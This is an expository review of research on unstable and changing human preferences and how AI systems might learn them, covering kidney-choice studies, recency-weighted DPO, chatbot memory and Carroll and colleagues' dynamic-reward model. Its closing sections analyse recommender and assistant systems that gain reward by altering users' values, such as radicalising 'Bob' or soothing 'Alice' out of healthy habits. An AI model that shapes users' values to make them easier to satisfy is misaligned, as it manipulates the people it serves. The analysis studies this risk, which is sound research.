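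Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeatedly asked people to make moral choices of the kind researchers use to train AI systems. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how many people depended on them. Participants answered 60 of these questions per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions appeared in every session, with the patients or their features in a different order. The researchers analysed participants who answered at least half of the questions, which left 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

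In the second study, people almost never changed their answers when one patient had a clear advantage. When the question divided participants, on average 12–14% of a person's answers differed from the one they gave most often. The figure was 10% for the one question in the first study that divided people to the same degree. The paper's abstract gives a wider range of 10–18%. Only five of the 52 people were perfectly consistent on all six questions.

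Carelessness explains little of this inconsistency. In the second study, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer to give answers that differed from their usual one. For one question, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, while the others took 9.1 seconds.

People were less consistent when choosing between two patients they valued about equally, as estimated by a Bradley-Terry model fitted to each person's choices. Boerstler and colleagues suggest that some may have been indifferent. Someone who thinks two patients have equal claims can pick one on Monday and the other on Tuesday without changing her principles. This makes learning harder, because close calls are the most informative questions about how a person weighs one feature against another, but she answers them least consistently.

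The researchers' measure of consistency ignores the order of the answers. A person who picked the first patient in five sessions and then the second in the next five would get the lowest possible score, 50%, and so would someone who picked each patient five times in no particular order. But the first record would be good evidence of a change of mind, because only two of the 252 ways to arrange five choices of each patient put all the choices of one before all the choices of the other.

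Boerstler and colleagues also looked for change in all 60 answers from each session. They fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often two models of the same person predicted the same choice for a new pair of patients. The predictions matched about 80% of the time. Some mismatches were inevitable, because 60 answers aren't enough to identify anyone's principles exactly. To estimate how many, the researchers simulated a participant who followed a fixed rule without error. Predictions from models of her sessions matched about 88% of the time.

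They interpret the gap of about 8 percentage points as evidence that people change how they decide. But the invented participant never changes her rule, and her answers contain no noise. A person with fixed values and noisy answers would also fall short of 88%. A fairer comparison would use a simulated participant with fixed values who errs as often as real participants do.

Models of different people agreed about 74% of the time, and models of the same person agreed only about 6 percentage points more often. People may have changed a lot between sessions, or their answers may have been too noisy to show how much people differed from one another.

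### Response instability and model instability

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study with a similar design. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions, and 132 completed all five. The sessions were about two days apart. Each contained 60 choices between kidney patients described by eight features, and six scenarios appeared twice in every session.

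The researchers distinguish response instability, where a person gives different answers to the same scenario, from model instability, where models fitted to different sessions make different predictions. Average response instability ranged from 6% to 20% across the six scenarios. It was lowest when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and higher when the features conflicted.

As in the earlier study, these figures are the share of a person's answers that differ from her usual one, which is lower than the chance that two of her answers differ. If everyone were equally inconsistent, 6% would correspond to about 11% of pairs of answers, and 20% to about 32%. Over the six answers that three sessions provide, someone who tossed a coin every time would score 34% on average, rather than 50%, because one patient will usually come out ahead by luck. For someone who completed three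 sessions, an instability of 20% is therefore more than half of what guessing would produce.

Keswani and colleagues found that answers were less stable for close calls, for people whose choices depended on many features, and, less clearly, for people who took longer to answer. They conclude that the instability isn't merely random noise. But the Bradley-Terry model, in which errors are random, also predicts more switching on close calls. The finding does show that it would be wrong to assume the same error rate for all questions.

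Their evidence on elapsed time is more relevant to drift. Models fitted to two sessions agreed less the longer the gap between the sessions (correlation −0.12). Noise in the answers would lower agreement equally at every interval, so it can't explain this decline. But the effect is small, accounting for less than 2% of the variation in ranks, and the intervals were short. Even people who completed all five sessions took just over eight days on average.

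Each repeated scenario appeared twice in a session, so the study could also have compared disagreement within sessions to disagreement between them, but Keswani and colleagues don't report the two rates separately. If people contradicted themselves as often within 20 minutes as they did days later, the inconsistency would be mostly noise. If they did so much less often within a session, the inconsistency could reflect moods, memory or drift, and the rates at longer intervals could help distinguish these.

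### Four groups and their proposed mechanisms

Keswani and colleagues divided participants at the median of each type of stability, which gave four groups:

| Answers | Fitted models | People | Features behind their choices | Proposed mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Few, and fewer over time | Growing reliance on the most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | More at first, and fewer over time | Growing reliance on the most important feature |
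| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Many throughout | Little change, but answers that vary because many features matter |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | The most, throughout | Large changes in the weight given to each feature, or more random answers |

The dividing lines are medians, so about half of the participants would count as unstable on each measure, however steady they were. The measure of model stability adds up the agreement between consecutive sessions, so someone who completed three sessions would score lower than an equally steady person who completed five, unless the researchers adjusted for missing sessions.

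The evidence for the last mechanism is weaker than it looks. Keswani and colleagues report that shifts in the weights of the least stable group grew strongly across sessions, with a correlation of 0.74. But they calculated the shift by adding up the squared changes from each session to the next. That total can never fall, and random errors in the fitted weights would be enough to make it grow. A better test would be to measure the distance between each session's weights and those from the first session, because that distance would stay about the same under noise alone but increase with drift.

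The gradual simplification in the first two groups can't come from a running total, because the researchers measured it separately in each session. They acknowledge at least two explanations. Participants may have grown tired and looked only at the feature they cared about most. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them by making the choices. A system should probably ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second.

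### Prediction errors

The researchers also tested how well AI models could predict each person's choices. When they trained a neural network on each person's own answers with the Bradley-Terry formula, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. The gap was 5 points for GPT-2, a small language model they trained on everyone's answers.

Noisy people are harder to predict under any model, so neither gap is evidence of drift. Suppose one participant picks the patient she values more 95% of the time, and another does so 79% of the time. A model given both participants' exact values would mispredict the first one's choices 5% of the time and the second one's 21% of the time. That 16-point gap would appear even if neither participant's values had changed.

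A better test is whether a model becomes less accurate as its training data ages, since noise alone would keep the error rate flat. Keswani and colleagues trained a model on one session and measured its errors on later sessions. For the least stable group, errors rose significantly with the number of questions since training for three of the four training sessions.

However, the fitted trend in the appendix implies that when the model learned from the first session, errors over the next 230 questions rose by about 4 points in the least stable group and about 2 points in the most stable group. When it learned from the second session, errors rose faster in the most stable group. The rise is therefore not specific to unstable people, and it could come from the simplification that the researchers found in the stable groups. The regression also overstates statistical significance, because it treats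 up to 28,219 observations from about 400 people as independent.

The study gives good evidence that people answer hard moral questions inconsistently, and weaker evidence that their ways of deciding shifted over a week. It can't show how many of those shifts were changes of values.

### Noise that looks like a change of values

Researchers can also mistake noise for a change of values. For more than fifty years, psychologists used the free-choice experiment as evidence that choosing something makes people like it more. Participants ranked or rated a set of items, chose between two they had placed close together, and ranked or rated the set again. The chosen item usually rose and the rejected one fell. The standard explanation was that people adjust their preferences to feel better about their choice.

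Chen and Risen proved in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the same result can appear when nobody's preferences change. The proof assumes only that rankings and choices both reflect people's preferences and that rankings contain some error. Suppose everyone in a group rates two posters at 7 out of 10, but the ratings are wrong. Half the group really likes the first poster 2 points more, and the other half likes the second 2 points more. Each person picks the poster she prefers. When they rate the posters again with fresh errors, the chosen poster will score 2 points higher on average, a difference that the first ratings missed and the choice revealed.

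An experiment with four-year-olds shows how easily stable preferences can be mistaken for changed ones. The researchers found three stickers that a child seemed to like equally, let the child choose between two of them, and then offered the rejected one against the third. The children picked the rejected sticker only 37% of the time, and the researchers concluded that rejecting it had made them like it less. But a child who picks A over B probably ranks the stickers in the order ABC, ACB or CAB, and C is above B in two of these three orders. Chen and Risen therefore expect about a third of the children to pick B over C even if their preferences haven't changed, which is close to the observed 37%.

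To separate the effect of choosing from the information in the choice, Chen and Risen changed the order of the steps. Participants ranked 15 art prints twice. Half of them chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth before the second ranking, as in the usual experiment, and the other half chose after it. The table gives the average number of places by which the chosen print rose and the rejected one fell, added together:

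| | Chose before the second ranking | Chose after the second ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment (80 people) | 2.20 | 1.75 |
| Second experiment (100 people) | 1.94 | 0.94 |

The movement in the right-hand column happened before people made the choice, so the choice can't have caused it. In the first experiment, the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. In the second, where people knew they would receive the print they chose, choosing first seemed to add about one place, but the evidence was borderline (p = 0.06).

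When the choice comes after both rankings, it can't have caused the change between them, but people's tastes may still have drifted for other reasons. If they had, later choices would have matched the second ranking better than the first, and the chosen print would again have appeared to rise. Chen and Risen tried to rule this out using the same logic as the three-wave method. They reasoned that if rankings measured changing tastes without error, the first ranking should not help to predict the choice once the second is known.

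They report that the first ranking did help, but their comparison doesn't test this directly. From their figures, 31 people in the first experiment ranked the two prints in the same order both times, and 28 of them (90%) then chose in line with the second ranking. Of the nine people who reversed the order, eight (89%) did so. Agreement with the first ranking therefore made almost no difference, although nine people are too few to be sure. Noise in the rankings is still a more plausible explanation than a change in people's taste in art within a single session.

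Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated participants whose preferences never changed. The simulated ratings moved apart after difficult choices and hardly at all after easy ones, as the psychological theory predicts for real people. The effect was largest with a moderate amount of noise in the ratings. Without noise, the choice would add no information to the first rating, and too much noise in the second rating would obscure whatever the choice had added.

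*When Flexibility Is Stable* describes other researchers' reply that the problem shrinks as choices become more random, because a random choice reveals nothing about what someone prefers. This is correct, but the choices in Chen and Risen's experiments were far from random, since 71% of people in the first and 77% in the second chose the print they had initially ranked higher.

The same mistake could mislead a company that monitors its users. Suppose ratings average 50 and have a reliability of 0.60. Users who rated documentaries at 95 in January will average about 77 in June even if nobody has changed, because very high ratings tend to include upward errors. A company that followed only these users would conclude that they were losing interest.

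### Choices can also change preferences

Later experiments that control for this problem still find that choosing changes preferences. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 such studies, with 2,191 participants in total. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), and they found no sign that selective publication explained it. Some experiments avoid the problem by fixing the choice in advance. *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* describes one in which participants' ratings of the options still moved apart, although the participants only believed they had made the choice.

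The effect of choosing on later ratings seems to depend on memory. In the first experiment in *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory* (Salti, El Karoui and colleagues, 2014), people rated holiday destinations twice on a scale from 1 to 8. Each person chose between some pairs of similar destinations before the second rating and between other pairs after it. Choosing before the second rating added 0.64 points to the gap between chosen and rejected destinations when a caption reminded people of their choices, and 0.25 points when there was no caption. Without captions, this increase appeared only for choices that people remembered.

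When a study asks the same question repeatedly, earlier answers can affect later ones. A person who remembers choosing the younger patient on Monday may favour younger patients more on Friday because of it. Her answers will then look steadier than her values were when the study began. Or she may repeat her earlier choice only to seem consistent, and researchers can't tell that from a real change of preference by looking at the ratings. In either case, her errors are no longer independent, which violates an assumption of the three-wave method.

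### Reasons, reflection and repeated questions

Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone, even over several sessions, can't show why someone changed, and they call for data about people's reasons. For example, some of their participants came to rely on fewer features. A participant might do this because they were tired or because they had settled on a principle. The choices could be identical in both cases, but the participant's explanation would probably differ.

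An explanation is most useful when later choices can test it. Suppose a participant says in the fourth session that she has stopped counting past drinking against patients because she now sees addiction as an illness. If her explanation is right, drinking should matter less in all her later choices, including those between patients she has never seen, and the weights of unrelated features should stay about the same. If she was just tired, the weights of several features should fall together and recover after she rests.

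People's explanations can also differ from what their choices suggest. Keswani and colleagues asked those who finished all five sessions to score the importance of each feature, then compared the scores with the weights in the fitted models. The mismatch was largest in the two groups with the steadiest answers. These people said that many features mattered, but their choices depended on only a few. The differences between groups were borderline (p = 0.05), and the researchers found no significant differences when they used rankings of the features or written descriptions of people's strategies instead of scores.

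Such a mismatch doesn't prove that people misunderstand themselves. Someone might always favour the patient with more years to gain and consider drinking only to break ties. She could truthfully say that drinking matters to her, even though it would rarely decide her choice and a fitted model would give it almost no weight. Asking her to choose between patients who differ only in their drinking would show whether it does affect her choices.

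Researchers can also show people their conflicting answers and ask what happened, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did with lotteries. For moral choices, the possible replies should include "I made a mistake", "I changed my mind" and "either patient would be fine". The last would identify the indifference that Boerstler and colleagues suspect. But people may claim a change of mind to avoid admitting that they answered carelessly. Seeing an old answer may also influence the new one, so it makes sense to collect the repeated choices before asking about the conflicts.

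Having participants choose again some weeks later, without a reminder, can then test the explanation. If the participant who mentioned addiction still ignores drinking, her explanation and her choices support each other. If she is counting it again, she may have been describing a passing thought, or she may have changed her mind again.

Repeating every question would be expensive and often unnecessary. Boerstler and colleagues consider a single session adequate when people have clear preferences, or when 80–90% stability is good enough. They recommend repetition for difficult questions with serious consequences. A developer could therefore ask the easy questions once and spend the money on repeating the close calls, with some repeats in the same session and others days and months later.

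## What goes wrong when drift is treated as noise?

A standard reward model ignores when people made their choices, so it treats a change of mind as noise. Suppose a woman compares a detailed answer with a short one 50 times and picks the detailed one 45 times. She then starts a busier job, and in the next 50 comparisons she picks the detailed one only 5 times. She has picked it 50 times out of 100, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled record puts her log-odds of choosing it at 0, which means indifference. Yet her log-odds for the detailed answer were about +2.2 before the change and are about −2.2 now.

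More data from before the change makes the problem worse. If the record held 500 old comparisons at the same 90%, she would have picked the detailed answer 455 times out of 550. The model's estimate of her log-odds would be +1.57, which is further from the truth, yet it would look more certain because its standard error would fall from 0.20 to 0.11.

### Recency weighting

A simple remedy is to give each comparison 0.95 times the weight of the one after it. The latest choice has a weight of 1, and the last choice before the woman's preference changed has a weight of about 0.08. The weighted estimate is that she picks the detailed answer 16% of the time, close to the true 10%. Adding another 450 comparisons from before the change would barely affect this estimate.

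The price is that the system throws away information about people who haven't changed. The 100 weighted comparisons are worth only about 39 equally weighted ones. For a stable person who picks A 90% of the time, the standard error of the estimated percentage rises from 3.0 points to 4.8. A sliding window, which uses only the most recent choices, involves the same trade-off:

| Method | Estimate for A if she changed 50 comparisons ago | Estimate for A if she changed 10 comparisons ago | Standard error for a stable person |
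|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all 100 | 50% | 82% | 3.0 points |
| Discount by 0.99 | 40% | 78% | 3.1 points |
| Discount by 0.95 | 16% | 58% | 4.8 points |
| Discount by 0.80 | 10% | 19% | 10.0 points |
| Use the last 50 | 10% | 74% | 4.2 points |
| Use the last 20 | 10% | 50% | 6.7 points |

The window of 50 does very well in the first column because it happens to start exactly when she changed. If she changed ten comparisons ago, only the steepest discount gets close to 10%, and it is also the least accurate for a stable person.

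*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) applies recency weighting to direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model, but it still uses the Bradley-Terry formula. The paper's version multiplies each comparison's contribution by a discount factor γ, such as 0.95, once for every time step since someone made the comparison. This takes people's present preferences as the target, which is a normative choice.

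The method doesn't assume that change is gradual. It assumes only a limit, B, on how far the values move in total, and enough data from every period. For a simple class of models with d features and T time steps, Son and colleagues set

γ = 1 − √(B / (dT))

More drift calls for a steeper discount, but a developer rarely knows the amount of drift, B, in advance. The guarantee also improves slowly with data. Halving the error bound takes 16 times as many comparisons, whereas standard methods need only four times as many when preferences stay fixed.

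The tests trained Llama 2, an older open language model, on data with simulated drift. In one test, the training labels shifted gradually over 100 time steps from American survey answers to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. Recency weighting predicted over 60% of the final preferences correctly, against about 55% for ordinary DPO. In other tests, the early labels came from one automatic judge and the later labels from another. The advantage of recency weighting reached 20 percentage points when the switch was recent and reversed most of the labels. Giving the model the date of each comparison, without giving recent ones more weight, made little difference.

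Two details make these results look better than a developer should expect. In one set of tests with a sudden change, the researchers calculated γ from the time of the change, which a real system would have to discover. They also report that recency weighting matched ordinary DPO when nothing changed, which seems to contradict the loss shown in the table. This is probably because they had so much data. A discount of 0.95 over 100 time steps reduces their 10,000 comparisons to the equivalent of about 3,900, which is still plenty for learning a shared preference. The loss would be noticeable for an assistant with 100 choices from one person.

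### Sliding windows and change detection

A sliding window method assumes that all the data in the window come from the same set of values. Son and colleagues tested one in a small simulation where values were steady, then moved gradually, then were steady again. The method eventually reached about the same accuracy as recency weighting but took more training steps, even when the window's length exactly matched the final steady period.

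A system can avoid discarding data from stable people by first checking whether a person has changed. *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2025) describes a method that keeps two averages of a user's behaviour, one over a short window and one that discounts older behaviour gradually. When the user changes, the short-window average moves first, so a large gap between the two suggests a change.

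Suppose the short average covers the woman's last ten choices and the long one discounts by 0.95. After she changes, the expected gap between the two passes 20 percentage points within five comparisons. Noise would produce a gap that large about 0.4% of the time if she had stayed at 90%, but about 6% of the time for someone who is torn and picks A half the time. A single threshold therefore gives many more false alarms for people who are torn, and a system that discarded their history at each alarm would never learn that they were torn.

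Change detection works best for sudden, lasting changes. A slow drift may never produce a large gap between recent choices and the long-run average, because the average shifts along with it. A passing mood can produce a large gap, causing the system to discard its older data and keep only a few unrepresentative choices.

### Values that follow a random walk

A random-walk model assumes that a person's values take a small random step in each period. The system estimates the current value and tracks how uncertain that estimate is. Each new observation moves the estimate by an amount that depends on the typical size of the steps and of the observation errors. The standard way to calculate this is the Kalman filter, and *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents* describes its own update rule as a simplified version of it.

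Suppose someone rates her interest in documentaries every week, with a typical error of 15 points. After many ratings the system's estimate is 80, and then she gives a rating of 50. If her interest typically moves by 3 points a week, the filter moves the estimate 18% of the way to the new rating, to 75. If her interest typically moves by 15 points a week, the filter moves the estimate 62% of the way, to 61. How much of the drop the system should treat as real change depends on both the error in her ratings and how much her interest typically moves, so it needs separate estimates of reliability and stability, which repeated measurements can give.

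When ratings come at regular intervals, the random-walk filter amounts to recency weighting. For the person whose interest moves by 3 points a week, each rating eventually counts 0.82 times as much as the next one. The filter also accounts for gaps between ratings. If she gives no ratings for ten weeks, her interest has had more time to move, so the filter moves its estimate 37% of the way to her next rating instead of 18%.

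The assumption of small steps suits gradual changes of taste but works poorly for the woman with the new job, because a filter tuned to small steps would treat her first short answers as errors. The filter also doesn't model a return to normal, so it would treat a bad week as the start of a trend.

### Correcting for random errors

Noise-robust methods start from the opposite assumption, that the person hasn't changed and some of the labels are wrong. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, suppose that chance reverses each label with a known probability ε, below one half. If L(A) is the usual penalty for a label that favours A, and L(B) the penalty for the reverse label, their method replaces L(A) with

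((1 − ε) × L(A) − ε × L(B)) / (1 − 2ε)

On average, this equals the penalty the correct labels would have given. In a test with film reviews, the researchers reversed 40% of the labels at random. Ordinary DPO then scored 0.88 out of 1, while the corrected version scored 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the correction needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data, which is about 1.6 times as much when 10% are wrong and 25 times as much when 40% are.

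When a person's preference really changes, the same correction makes the estimate less accurate. It converts an observed rate q of picking A into an estimate of (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). Suppose the woman has made ten choices since her preference changed, and picked the detailed answer in only one of them. Over her whole record, she has picked it 46 times out of 60, or 77%. With ε at 10%, the correction raises this to 83%, although she now picks the detailed answer only 10% of the time. The correction treats some of her new choices as errors, so it moves the estimate further toward the preference she has given up.

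Chowdhury and colleagues did not test changing preferences, so these effects are inferred from their formula. The correction would exaggerate the old preference until the pooled estimate crosses 50%, but it wouldn't delay that crossing. The formula contains no dates, so nine reversed labels in a row have the same effect as nine scattered over a year. Developers also have to choose ε, the assumed error rate, which the paper recommends tuning on held-out data. If those data mix old and new choices, a change of mind could look like a high error rate.

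### People who are still learning what they like

Choices can also drift when a person's tastes stay the same but she learns more about the options. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies this case. In a multi-armed bandit problem, someone chooses repeatedly between options whose average payoffs she doesn't know. In the assistive version, she tells a robot which option she wants, the robot decides which one she gets, and only she finds out how good it was.

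Suppose a woman orders lunch through an assistant. She knows an Italian restaurant well and has tried a Thai one once, on a bad day. She asks for Italian food from then on, and an assistant that orders whatever she has requested most often will always order it. If the Thai restaurant is better on average, neither she nor the assistant will learn that. Chan and colleagues prove that this happens with positive probability. The same assistant would make only a limited number of mistakes for someone who already knew what she liked and asked for it most often.

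Recency weighting can't solve this problem, because her latest orders contain no information about food she has stopped trying. The assistant has to suggest the Thai restaurant now and then. Chan and colleagues prove that if she most often requests whichever option has been best so far, an assistant that explores at a slowly falling rate can bring the average loss to zero.

They also simulated people who chose between four options over 50 rounds, using five ways of learning. The table shows how much a trained assistant added to their total reward, depending on what it assumed about them:

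| How the person chooses | Assistant has the right model of her learning | Assistant assumes she knows what she likes but makes errors |
|---|---|---|
| Usually the best option so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each option in proportion to the chance that it is best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
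| Close to the optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Treating learning as error made four of the five worse off than having no help. The most surprising result is in the second row, for the person who switches after every failure. Each of her requests shows whether her last choice went well, which the assistant can't see directly. A noise model would discount her switches because they look erratic. With the right model, the assistant brought her close to the best result that anyone achieved alone.

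The benefit depends on knowing how the person learns. When the assistant assumed the wrong kind of learning, it often did harm too. Chan and colleagues simulated people with simple strategies, and real people's ways of learning are harder to specify.

### Assistants that remember their users

Chatbots that keep plain-language notes about a user across conversations face the same problem. Most retrieve the old notes whose text most closely resembles the current request. *Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences* (2026) argues that this fails when preferences change, since an outdated note can resemble the request as closely as an up-to-date one. It proposes choosing notes by how much they improve the system's predictions about the user.

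One alternative, favouring recent notes, catches most genuine changes but also records many false ones. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) tested it on 480 simulated conversations. It followed 85.7% of genuine changes, but it also recorded a change in 41.2% of cases where the user was being sarcastic, had made a typo or had given only weak evidence. The paper's own system followed 83.5% of genuine changes and accepted only 8.9% of the false ones. If one apparent change in ten is genuine, about 19% of the changes the recency method records will be real, compared with about 51% for the paper's system.

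Hossain and colleagues' system stores preferences in three layers that fade at different speeds. Without new evidence, a lasting preference loses half its strength in about 69 days, one tied to a project in 7 days, and a passing goal in less than a day and a half. The system overwrites a lasting preference only after repeated evidence. When it is unclear how to handle a statement, the system can ask the user, up to about once in twelve interactions. Its test scores may be inflated because the same generator produced the training and test conversations, although the test users and topics were new.

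Evidence about real people is scarcer. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Every two weeks, participants named an experience they had planned and rated six preferences it might affect, from 1 to 7. They rated the same six again at the next survey. After 17.5% of the 470 experiences that went ahead, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least 3 points.

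Some of that movement is probably noise. If error alone moved each rating by 3 points or more 13% of the time, independently of the others, about 18% of experiences would meet the same test. No baseline was subtracted from the 17.5%, though planned experiences that fell through could have provided one.

Li and colleagues used the figure to set how often preferences change in simulated conversations lasting six months. In one, a woman who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice, but never says so. A language model must then pick, from five options, the reply that suits her now. The best of 25 models was right 52.8% of the time. When wrong, all 25 chose the outdated preference more often than the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly, but the average was only slightly higher (29.2%). Models were only 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed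 preferences than on unchanged ones, so most of their errors had other causes.

Relying on recent messages didn't help here either, as the best model's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to 42.8% when it saw only the ten most recent. The evidence of change was a new job or a diagnosis, and no method of weighting the user's past statements can derive a new preference from either. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy by 22 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 11, even though both models had already seen the relevant conversations.

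One way to supply such a sentence is to record the change itself. *TransMem* (2026) describes a memory that stores the old preference, the new one and the change between them as a single entry. In an example from *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), which covers only one benchmark user, a running summary that crossed out her old liking for spicy food and pork served her better than a search through old notes.

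The amount of change in a benchmark also affects which method looks best. *EvoArena* (2026) plans one to five updates for about 85% of eligible preferences. In logs of real behaviour, *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) found that 77% of 1,554 sustained interests were reinforced over time and 13% faded. The two figures measure different things, and an interest may fade in the logs because a platform stopped showing the topic. Still, a system tuned on a benchmark where most preferences change will probably abandon a typical user's preferences too quickly.

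Some apparent changes in preference are only changes in situation. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) describes a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee but is at a market with just enough credit for coffee from the urn. The right advice is to take the urn coffee, but a system that then recorded a new preference would be wrong the next day. Current models tend to make the opposite mistake, applying a stored preference where it doesn't fit. When eight models wrote replies for pairs of situations in which the stored preference suited only one, they applied it to both in 71% to 92% of pairs.

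### Matching the method to the change

No single rule handles all of these patterns, because each method assumes a particular kind of change:

| Pattern | Suitable method | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Stable values with random errors | Pool all the data, and correct for errors if their rate is known | Artificially reversed labels |
| Slow drift | Recency weighting or a random walk | Simulated drift |
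| Sudden, lasting change | Change detection, or a steep discount | Simulated drift |
| Preferences that depend on the situation | Record the situation with each choice | Simulated conversations |
| A person learning about the options | Model the learning, and suggest untried options | Simulated people |
| A life event with no new choices yet | Ask the person, and record the change | Simulated conversations, with rates of change based on real ratings |

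The studies of real people, including Keswani and colleagues' study of kidney choices, measured instability but did not show which of these methods handles it best.

A developer who doesn't know the pattern can compare methods by how well they predict later choices. The usual test, which holds back a random sample of the data, would favor the wrong method here. A random sample of the woman's record contains as many old choices as new ones, so the pooled estimate of 50% fits it better than the recency-weighted estimate of 16% (an average penalty of 0.69 against 1.01, where lower is better). On her next choices, the pooled estimate's penalty is still 0.69, but the recency-weighted estimate's falls to 0.34.

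## Whose values should a system serve when a person changes?

Detecting a change of values, even perfectly, does not settle whether a system should follow it. Suppose Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order a burger. Both instructions are clear, so there is no noise to remove. Recency weighting would favor the second, but only because its designer has already decided that present preferences count most.

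Which of Alice's values the assistant should serve depends largely on why she changed. She may have recovered, she may be giving in to an impulse she would reject on reflection, or the assistant may have caused the change. If it scores better when she is content, it may have learned to soothe her worries about her health instead of encouraging her to eat well. She is now happy with burgers, but the earlier Alice would have been horrified. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to introduce a model in which a system's actions can alter the values it is supposed to serve.

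### A model in which actions change values

An ordinary reinforcement learning problem has states of the world, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. The dynamic-reward model adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects her evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and an action can change θ as well as the world. The same event can therefore have different scores, depending on which cognitive state's reward function is used.

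Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever a good learning method would infer from her in her current state. By this definition, eating breakfast gives her a new reward function, although few people would say that her values have changed. Their model therefore covers more than value drift. They accept this because existing methods can't separate values from moods and beliefs either.

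The main example is Bob, whose recommendation system can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and being left alone returns him to his original state. With his original values, he scores being left alone at +10 and seeing a conspiracy theory at −100. With his altered values, he scores being left alone at −100 and seeing a conspiracy theory at +100.

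Suppose the system maximises Bob's satisfaction as it occurs, scoring each step by the values he has at the time. The first conspiracy theory costs 100 points, but each later one earns 100:

| Steps the system plans for | Total if it never shows the content | Total if it always shows the content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

From three steps onwards, changing Bob gives the higher total, because the system's actions can affect his values and his altered values are easier to satisfy. The system does not need a goal of promoting conspiracy theories to do this.

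If Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, −100 may seem too small a penalty. Over ten steps, he would have to score the first exposure below −800 for the system to leave him alone. But if the original Bob may lower his score to prevent the change, the altered Bob may raise his own to bring it about, and neither has a reason to stop.

Adding up satisfaction can even produce a result that every version of a person rejects. In another of the paper's examples, someone originally gives +5 to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. After her values are altered, she gives them +25 and +20. Both versions prefer being left alone by 5 points, but the altered one scores each option 20 points higher. Over ten steps, leaving her alone earns 50 points and influencing her until the last step earns 185, so the system influences her. These totals are meaningful only if a point means the same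 before and after the change, which is a normative assumption. It fails if the user has only become a more generous rater.

### Serving only the values a person started with

An obvious remedy is to fix the person's initial values and judge everything by them. The system then gains nothing by making her easier to please. Over three steps, Bob's case looks like this:

| Values that score each step | Never show the content | Always show the content |
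|---|---|---|
| Those Bob has at the time | 30 | 100 |
| His initial values | 30 | −300 |
| His final values | 30 | 300 |

Using Bob's initial values protects him, but only because he started with values that most people would want to protect. If he had already been a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his values, it would have shown him conspiracy theories forever. If he had begun to lose interest, it would have drawn him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Their second example is a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and keeps encouraging those patterns when he might otherwise have questioned them.

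Regularly updating the reward model may not help. If the system has kept someone in her old state, she will express the same preferences when it asks again, and the new data will seem to confirm that she never wanted to change.

A system that serves a person's initial values can also change that person for the worse. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it until his assistant motivates him, but once he becomes a poet he hates it and scores each further step at −10. A system that serves his initial values will keep him writing regardless of what he now wants.

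### Eight definitions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide which values should count. They look for two kinds of failure. The system may influence the person in ways the person might not want, or it may be so cautious that it is useless.

| Definition | Values that judge the system | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | Often favours making her easier to satisfy |
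| Final reward | Those she has at the end | Ignores her earlier objections, so it gives even more reason to change her |
| Initial reward | Those she had at the start | Can lock her in, or push her into a life she comes to hate |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the system | Gives up on helping her improve on that path, and can still push Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | Rules out helpful influence, and often leaves inaction as the only option |
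| Myopic reward | Those she has now, for the next step only | Can still influence her within one step, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Requires someone to choose the set, and can still lead her away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

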